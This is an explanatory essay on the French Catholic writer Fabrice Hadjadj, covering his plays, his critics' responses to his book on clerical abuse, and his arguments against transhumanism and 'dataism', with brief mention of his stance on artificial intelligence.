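A writer who calls himself a clown excuses his failures in advance, which makes him hard to refute. Hadjadj takes similar liberties with structure, inviting readers to take the chapters of *Réussir sa mort* and *Le Paradis à la porte* in any order. The article defends this as a challenge to rationalist logic, but concedes that a cynic might see an excuse for not making a long essay cohere. The scene in which his neighbour rings keeps the clown idea from being too comfortable, because Hadjadj casts himself as the respectable householder and places the clown outside.

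### The open window

A passage in *Réussir sa mort* shows how Hadjadj moves from theology to household objects. In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas asks whether Christ was killed by others or by himself. Aquinas answers that the executioners killed Christ directly, but that Christ was also indirectly a cause of his own death because, being God, he could have stopped them and did not. Aquinas compares this to holding a person responsible for a soaking if he fails to shut the window and the rain comes in.

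Aquinas uses the window only to distinguish two kinds of cause, but Hadjadj also sees in it a picture of Christ, who could protect himself and instead presents his "infinite vulnerability for us to attack". Hadjadj writes that when it rains nowadays, he and his wife don't close the windows at once. They watch the drops spatter the pillow and soak the quilt, and sometimes they are moved to tears.

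Hadjadj typically works patiently through a fine distinction, then shortens his sentences and ends with something anybody could see or touch. Here he ends with an open window that lets in both weather and light, without trying to prove that God is behind it. A reader who has followed him will probably see ordinary things, such as a wet quilt, differently for a day or two.

The argument has a gap. Hadjadj may ruin his own quilt if he likes, and Christ consents to his own suffering. But if God permits evil the way someone leaves a window open, that evil also harms other people, many of whom never consented to it.

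### Two plays

Hadjadj wrote about such a case a year later in *Massacre des innocents*, which he subtitled "scenes of domestic strife and tragedy". According to Matthew's Gospel, King Herod had the infant boys of Bethlehem killed in the hope of killing Jesus, whose parents had already fled with him to Egypt. In the third scene, a shepherd whose son the soldiers have slaughtered rages at God. He shouts until his voice gives out and turns into bleating, then realises that he is like a shorn, shivering lamb waiting to be sacrificed in the Temple.

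The man's grief reduces his speech to an animal noise, so the scene literally stages the unsayable. No character explains why his son had to die. The article presents the scene as Hadjadj's finest treatment of what the unsayable means for Jews, and it is hard to watch Jewish children die in a modern play without thinking of the Holocaust. A Jewish spectator might object to the lamb, because Christians call Christ the Lamb of God, and the image implicitly gives the shepherd's loss a Christian meaning he has not asked for.

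Hadjadj wrote *Gabbatha*, a passion play, to go with a polyptych (a painting in many panels) by the French artist Arcabas. The title is the name John's Gospel gives to the pavement where Pontius Pilate sat in judgment on Jesus. Archaeologists in Jerusalem found what looks like a board game scratched into ancient flagstones that tradition identifies with this pavement, though many now date them to the second century. Hadjadj took the idea of a game from this carving.

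The performance follows the *jeu de l'oie*, or game of the goose, a children's race game in which players throw dice to move along a track. Audience members throw the dice, and the number determines which of the paintings lights up. The actors then play the matching scene. The order of scenes can vary between performances, and some scenes may not come up. Hadjadj calls the result a "spectacle or anti-spectacle".

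He explains the purpose in a short essay at the front of *Passion-Résurrection*. He writes that the Gospel is a murder story, the only one in which readers discover that they are the murderer, and that anyone who hasn't discovered this has never read it. An audience can watch an ordinary passion play from a safe distance and disapprove of Pilate, but in this one their own throw of the dice brings on the next scene of the suffering. In the Gospels, soldiers similarly cast lots for Christ's clothes.

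Chance has limits in the play, which suits a writer who believes in providence. The players are free to throw, and their throws matter, but every square belongs to the story of the Passion, so no throw can change the ending everybody knows.

### Books since 2019

Hadjadj has continued to change genres. After *À moi la gloire* ("glory to me"), he wrote his first fiction for teenagers, *L'Attrape-malheur*, with drawings by Tom Tirabosco. Its hero is Jakob Traum, the only son of two millers, who has a strange gift, according to La Joie de Lire's *The bad luck catcher, volume 1*. Translate Swiss Books' *The Bad Luck Catcher* lists the trilogy's volumes as *Entre la meule et les couteaux* ("between the millstone and the knives"), *Des forêts aux foreuses* ("from forests to drills") and *Un berceau dans les batailles* ("a cradle in the battles"). Hadjadj also wrote *Life Is Mission* with the theologian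 Eloy Bueno de la Fuente, published by Urbaniana University Press.

The Catholic publisher Mame brought out *Écologie tragique* in May 2024. According to the blurb that the bookseller Readzis carries, Hadjadj rejects both the idealising of nature and despair about it. Nature's fertility is inseparable from violence and death, and he wants ecologists to accept this contradiction without trying to resolve it. The idea closely resembles his pairing of the ineffable and the unsayable, in which the same ordinary thing can bring both fullness and death to mind. Stated this generally, it is too broad to guide a specific policy decision, such as whether to build a dam.

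His other book of 2024 has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Lobos disfrazados de corderos* (Hadjadj, 2024), the Spanish edition of *Des loups déguisés en agneaux* ("wolves disguised as lambs"), collects two talks. He gave one at a university meeting in Fribourg about the sexual abuse committed by the Dominican brothers Thomas and Marie-Dominique Philippe and by Jean Vanier, the founder of the L'Arche communities for people with intellectual disabilities. Many Catholics had revered all three as holy men. He wrote the other talk for the anniversary of a charity that helps street children in Manila.

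Hadjadj argues that people can abuse only good things, so every horror involves some good that somebody has degraded. In his view, a Christian bears witness to Christ's holiness, not his own, so people can receive something true from a community whose founder led a double life. Hadjadj also warns that false compassion can disguise a murderer. He thinks real compassion means staying with the other person, and that suffering has value only in making that possible.

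Medina Balguerías (2025), reviewing the book in the Spanish journal *Razón y Fe*, praised its humour and truthfulness, its insistence that mercy must not be separated from justice, and its warning against treating adult believers as spiritual children. She thought Hadjadj avoided easy extremes because he began by placing himself last among sinners.

Angulo Ordorika (2025), a theologian at the Universidad Loyola Andalucía, was much more critical in *Estudios Eclesiásticos*. She agreed with Hadjadj that the Church should not swing from ignoring abuse to calling every kind of bad practice "abuse". But she found it disconcerting, and disrespectful to victims, that he kept calling these crimes an *affaire*. She thought he wrote as a member of a wounded Church, not as someone who had listened to the people directly harmed. In her view, his suggestion that we are all in some way wolves risks downplaying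 the guilt of actual abusers. She also thought that calling the drama "above all spiritual" leaves the institution with little responsibility.

Her last objection is the most serious. Hadjadj isn't excusing anybody, since he says that God forbids us to judge persons but commands us to judge their actions. Some of his former students, who felt they owed much to Marie-Dominique Philippe, even accused him of following the crowd in condemning Philippe. But a doctrine about sin and grace cannot explain why superiors protected these men for so long, or what rules would have stopped them. His humility guards well against self-righteousness but is less useful to a victim who wants to know who was responsible.

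### Admirers and scholars

Most of the praise for Hadjadj comes from sympathetic sources. *Libération* was an exception when it called him a leading thinker of the "cathosphère", the world of French Catholic websites and blogs, in 2016. The article's headline referred to "patron saints" in the plural, though, so he was presumably not the only one it singled out. Charles Chaput, then Archbishop of Philadelphia, called him "one of the finest Catholic minds for decades" in a preface to the English translation of *Résurrection, mode d'emploi*, but prefaces rarely criticise. Chaput had also joined the Pontifical Council for the Laity in the same round of appointments as Hadjadj. The mathematician Laurent Lafforgue's tribute is more interesting because he describes how the writing affects him. He said Hadjadj's pages often leave him dumbfounded and off balance, yet he recognises them as true.

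The Aston article found very little about him in academic journals, and suggested that one reason might be that he mixes theology, philosophy and theatre. Philosophers can easily assume that he is a subject for theologians, and theologians may leave him to the critics. Hadjadj refuses to pose as an accursed poet. He says in the article that he is grateful, and still surprised, when anyone picks up his books.

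Scholars have not neglected Hadjadj completely. Zanola's *Lire Fabrice Hadjadj* (2011) had already discussed his principal books over eleven pages in the journal *Plaisance*. Since then, Román Vaca has studied his idea of the flesh, and the two Spanish reviews of 2025 take his ideas seriously enough to argue with them. Much of this attention comes from Catholic institutions in Italy and Spain. Language can hardly explain his neglect in France, but it may contribute elsewhere. At the time of the Aston article, only two of his books were available in English, the one on the resurrection and *L'Agneau mystique*.

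### Does he write to persuade?

The Aston article bases its reading of Hadjadj on his claim that he writes to produce something, not to communicate. The claim fits how he works, since he discovers what he thinks by writing and so can't have a message ready beforehand.

But a writer may discover a conviction while writing and then want others to share it. *La Foi des démons* argues from premises to a conclusion, against opponents. *La Profondeur des sexes* is meant to change how people think about sex, and when Hadjadj tells Catholics in a Lent lecture that they have grown too comfortable, he presumably wants them to change. Ediciones Encuentro promotes the book on abuse as a plea for faith. That is a publisher's description, but Medina Balguerías also felt that the book's ironies were inviting her to conversion.

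The best evidence against the claim is Hadjadj's own prologue to that book, which he describes as closer to poetry than to theology. He reports that some people have told him they found faith or a vocation through his books and lectures, and that one or two did so by watching him change a nappy while shouting at his teenage son about an untidy bedroom. He doesn't say that he set out to convert them. But he worries about what would happen to what he has "transmitted" if he too fell into disgrace, and he asks people to spare whatever good others have taken from his work.

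His description of himself fits the plays better. In *Gabbatha*, dice can leave out half the scenes, so an audience would struggle to extract a thesis from a performance. But he opened the printed play with an essay that tells readers who the murderer is.

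## What has he said about technology, transhumanism and artificial intelligence?

La Joie de Lire, which publishes Hadjadj's fiction for teenagers, describes his essays as dealing with salvation, technique and the body. He treats these as almost one subject, because he thinks technology now offers a rival kind of salvation, largely from the body. He was already complaining in *La Profondeur des sexes* (2008) that people had begun to treat their own bodies as raw material. He has said much less about artificial intelligence.

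### Anders and Charbonneau

According to *I know why the philosopher sings*, Hadjadj is a long-time reader of Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German Jewish philosopher of technology. Anders's idea closest to his own is "Promethean shame", from a 1956 book on the obsolescence of human beings. Anders describes visiting an exhibition of machines with a friend, who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought the man was ashamed of his hands because they were clumsy next to such perfect machines and, more deeply, ashamed of having been born instead of made. Hadjadj finds the same shame in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence.

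His other influence is Bernard Charbonneau (1910–1996), one of France's first ecological thinkers. In *Le Jardin de Babylone* (1969), Charbonneau argued that industrial civilisation protects nature only to exploit it better. Hadjadj used Charbonneau's garden in one of his plays.

### Jeanne and the posthumans

*Jeanne et les posthumains, ou le sexe de l'ange* (2013) is set in a future world state called DéMo (*Démocratie mondiale*). The subtitle means "the sex of the angel", and in Catholic teaching angels have no bodies. DéMo mostly governs gently. Commercial farms breed its citizens to genetic standards, and sex takes place on a software platform, Playbox IV. One satirical detail, reported in *Hadjadj* (Gutiérrez González, 2022), a Spanish-language study of Hadjadj's case against transhumanism, is that women who don't want to gain much weight can carry a pet in the womb instead of a child.

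The heroine, Joan d'Ark Market, works at a supermarket checkout. Like Joan of Arc, she hears a voice, but hers tells her to sleep with her co-worker Valentin. Hadjadj defended the joke in 2018, arguing that in a world that has almost lost the natural order, her fornication is a step back toward it.

Two "psycho-engineering" counsellors interview her three times to find out what she does in the city's hanging gardens, Hadjadj's homage to Charbonneau. "Nothing. Precisely nothing," she answers. She lies on the grass, listens to the wind and notices that every leaf is different.

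Joan is found to be pregnant, and the child has an unidentified congenital condition. The counsellors insist on an abortion but give her a consent form, because citizens of DÉMo are still supposed to choose. She asks whether she can return to the gardens if she signs. Then she remembers a blackbird that sang there, as birds do "even when there is a war on". The leaves had given her a glimpse of what Hadjadj calls the ineffable, and death also enters the garden with the dark bird. In the end the counsellors force her to undergo the *Grand pardon*, a procedure that suppresses rebels' memories along with their wayward ideas.

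As in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, most people in DéMo seem content, and the play shows well how a society could take something away and leave nobody able to say what was missing. It is weaker as a case against the technology itself, because much of the horror comes from the coercion. Somebody who approves of IVF and legal abortion would be just as appalled by a state that bullies a woman into an abortion and then wipes her memory.

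### From gift to data

Hadjadj writes in *L'Aubaine d'être né en ce temps* (2015) that the human body used to be *donum*, a gift, and has become *data*. The pun plays on two related Latin words, as *data* originally meant "things given". People collect and process data instead of giving thanks for it, as they would for a gift. He also says in the book that the expert has replaced the father.

Two years later, in *Dernières nouvelles de l'homme*, he wrote that nobody can criticise technology without criticising capitalism. He borrowed the phrase "techno-economic paradigm" from Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015), and he likes how close the French words for cash and digital are (*numéraire* and *numérique*). In the same book he says that a Bach cello suite played too fast is only noise, because things have their own tempo. He applies this to the immortality that transhumanists hope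 for. An upgraded being would have to keep updating itself to compete with newer versions, so the transhumanist "immortal" would be "super-perishable", as Gutiérrez González quotes him.

Hadjadj opened his 2018 Lenten lectures at Notre-Dame by telling leading Parisian Catholics that a man of the present age would not have come with his "poor body of flesh and blood". Such a man would have stolen their browsing histories and used a powerful algorithm to work out what was likely to interest them. Hadjadj said that he, by contrast, hesitated and stammered, and wasn't even sure he wanted to interest anyone. He suggested that the greatest favour he could do them might be a long period of silence and boredom, to lead them into the desert. Lent recalls the forty days Jesus spent in the desert.

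The jibe is a good one, though speakers have always studied their audiences, and Hadjadj obviously knew how to hold an audience. Many people also watched him on YouTube, where recommendation software does more or less what he described. Software can imitate a hesitant voice too, so the stammer proves little by itself. He could offer his physical presence, at least to those in the cathedral.

As Lent began that year, Hadjadj also gave Musumeci an interview on ecology. Drawing on the biologist Ernst Haeckel, who coined the word, he defined ecology as the science of relationships between living beings, which never considers one of them in isolation. Musumeci notes that Hadjadj came to the subject by thinking about the flesh, sexuality and the family. This unusual route follows from his view of the body. In *L'Aubaine* he had called the sexed body the last bastion of natural life, so he would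 find it odd to protect forests while handing human birth over to engineers.

### Why stay human?

In his 2019 essay *Pourquoi donner la vie à un mortel?* ("Why give life to a mortal?"), Hadjadj argues that if a child exists only to continue the tribe, its death matters less, because the tribe goes on. But if each child is an end in itself, incomparable and greater than the universe, it seems senseless to give that child a life that will decay and stop. He thinks parents who do it anyway show confidence in eternal life, whether or not they know it.

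The essay also attacks the hope of a technically enhanced superintelligence. Following Thomas Aquinas, Hadjadj says that human beings need their senses to think, and that reason goes wrong when it is separated from the body and from the line of generations. He concludes, roughly, that our reason needs our animality. Software without a body already does a good deal that people used to call reasoning, so his claim works better as an account of how humans come to understand things than as a prediction about what machines can do.

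By 2021, when he spoke to El Debate, Hadjadj thought the old quarrels about progress had been replaced by a new question: if technology can produce children without sex, slow ageing and alter the brain, why go on living in a body that suffers and dies? He said that people now prefer their computers to their own flesh. He also described a second temptation, to live like a dog, at peace with its master and free of moral problems. This is a shrewd addition, because some people who don't want to be superhuman would still like to be rid of their conscience. Hadjadj wants to refuse both temptations and carry on "the human drama of history".

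His remedy was to live with other people in the flesh. Speaking by video from Fribourg, he pointed out that he and the interviewer were not together even then. He thought people have enough ideas about the family but too few habits that make a home, such as sharing bread, wine and talk, even with enemies. But he didn't want Christians to retreat into closed communities. He said a small community can restore people's faith, but they must then go out and learn from non-Christians, or the community may become a sect.

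### Dataism and "natural intelligence"

Hadjadj complained to López Campos in 2025 about the loss of sensation, comparing people's eyes to wide-open mouths that try to swallow images that destroy one another, until they can't see anything. In Exaudi's *Fabrice Hadjadj presents Incarnatus est* (2026), an article promoting his Madrid school, he condemns an age of "the head without hands, reason without heart", to which the school is his practical answer.

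When he launched it in February 2026, he named "dataism" as the enemy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had popularized the word ten years earlier in *Homo Deus*, and Hadjadj's pun on *donum* and *data* shows that the idea was not new to him. Conservatives liked this part of his message best. Balén and Landetxea, who rejected his contrast between gardeners and soldiers, praised his remarks on the obsession with mere data and the need to form real people instead of consumers of information.

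His most direct remark on artificial intelligence dates from the same launch. Navalpotro reports that Hadjadj proposes "to test natural intelligence" rather than attack or denounce artificial intelligence. The quotation is translated from Spanish, and the original verb was probably *probar*, which can also mean to prove or to taste, and any of these meanings would suit him. He seems to want a school where people find out what human intelligence can do by using it.

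This is a proposal about education. Hadjadj did not say which AI systems worry him or what he thinks they can do. He is also not known to have discussed AI safety (the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm) or how governments should regulate AI.

On 15 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He chose the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and capital, and presented the text himself ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). No comment by Hadjadj on the encyclical has come to light, but he writes for newspapers often enough that one may well exist.

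### The argument and where it needs faith

Hadjadj never sets out his whole case in order, but the books and interviews fit together roughly like this:

1. A human being is a living body, born of two other people and certain to die. It is a mistake to think of a mind that merely uses a body.
2. People think, love and become free through that body, with its senses, its parents and its limits.
3. Transhumanists treat sexual procreation, ageing and death as defects to engineer away.
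4. If they succeeded, they would have replaced the human being they set out to improve.
5. People lose touch with bodily life when they stop practising it, so the remedy is to practise it again, through craft, song and shared meals.

An unbeliever could accept much of this. Aristotle had already described human beings as rational animals. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, arguing without theology, distinguishes *being* a body from *having* one, and fears that people whose parents chose their genes could not see themselves as their parents' equals. Learning carpentry doesn't require religious belief either. Hadjadj likes wood because it is demanding to work with. The craftsman has to wait for it and can't take back a wrong cut, whereas metal is easier to fit into a factory's schedule.

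Hadjadj draws on his faith to explain why a mortal life is worth having and giving. In 2017 he proposed four "returns": to our condition as creatures, to parenthood and being someone's child, to the earth, and to the table and the bed. An atheist could make the last three, but the first means accepting that God made us and that we are wounded and redeemed. In 2021 he went further, saying that one has to believe that God is flesh to accept remaining human. That is surely too strong, since plenty of atheists know they will die, have children who will die, and would not swap places with a machine.

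Christianity also makes the argument harder for Hadjadj in one respect. Christians hope to rise with bodies that never die, and he has written a book about the resurrection, so he can't believe that people would stop being human if they stopped dying. He must object to people manufacturing immortality when they should receive it from God, and that objection will mean little to someone who doesn't expect God to give it.

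His own play shows that the remedy has a limit too. Joan does everything Hadjadj would recommend. She lies on the grass, listens to the birds and conceives a child, but the state still gets into her head. In a later book he mocks the excuse that if "we" don't build cyborg children the Chinese will, so he knows that competition drives this technology. Shared suppers won't do much to reduce that competition. Laws and treaties might, but he has not said which ones he would want.

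### Medicine and the charge of reaction

Transhumanists have a good reply to this, which is that medicine already changes what nature gives us. In *L'homme augmenté existe déjà !* ("Augmented man already exists!", 2017), an interviewer asks Maxime Derian whether people who can cure terrible diseases and talk to anyone in the world aren't already augmented. A vaccinated child has an immunity she wasn't born with, and nobody thinks her less human for it.

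Many critics of transhumanism accept repair but reject enhancement, a distinction that is hard to maintain. In a French debate covered in Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018), Testart, a biologist who helped to produce France's first IVF baby, drew the line at eugenics, which he called another word for transhumanism. Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur, replied that IVF can be used for either medicine or augmentation.

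Hadjadj dislikes IVF even as a treatment, so he draws his line somewhere other than between repair and enhancement. He takes up a joke by the essayist Philippe Muray, *in vitro veritas* ("truth in the test tube"), and contrasts it with *in utero caritas* ("love in the womb"). He seems to accept medicine that helps the body do what it normally does, and to object when technicians create a life outside the body. His line is clearer, but he then has to explain what is wrong when IVF produces a healthy child who is loved.

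The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache made a similar point against Michael Sandel, the American philosopher who argues that designing children replaces gratitude for a gift with a drive for mastery. They said there is no evidence that parents would think less of a child they had designed. The psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues found that parents generally have warm relationships with children conceived through IVF, which supports Bostrom and Roache, although IVF involves much less design. Also, if life is a gift, somebody must have given it, and some parents never meant to have a child. Sandel doesn't make clear who the giver is, and Gutiérrez González thinks Hadjadj improves on him by naming God. Naming God does make the argument more complete, but it loses the secular readers Sandel was trying to keep.

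His case is strongest against copying a mind into a computer, where the body disappears. It is weak against a drug that would give people twenty more healthy years, because they would still have parents and senses, and they would still die.

*I know why the philosopher sings* concedes that Hadjadj "would be classed as reactionary" on technology and gender theory, but finds the category too crude for him. That seems right about technology, because a reactionary wants to return to the past, whereas *L'Aubaine* criticizes believers for lamenting the times in which providence placed them. He told El Debate that he was not a progressive, but also that the future of the human being is a problem of hope and not a political issue.

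The label fits better on gender. He thinks sexual difference is something people receive, and he fears that technology will turn it into something they construct. His play *Jeanne* examines the personal drama of a transgender character, one of its main characters. The El Debate interviewer suggested that "gender ideology", a term critics use, shows the same lack of faith in the flesh as transhumanism, but Hadjadj answered only about transhumanism. The comparison is doubtful because people who change their sex characteristics usually want to feel at home in their bodies, which is nearly the opposite of wanting to leave them for a computer.
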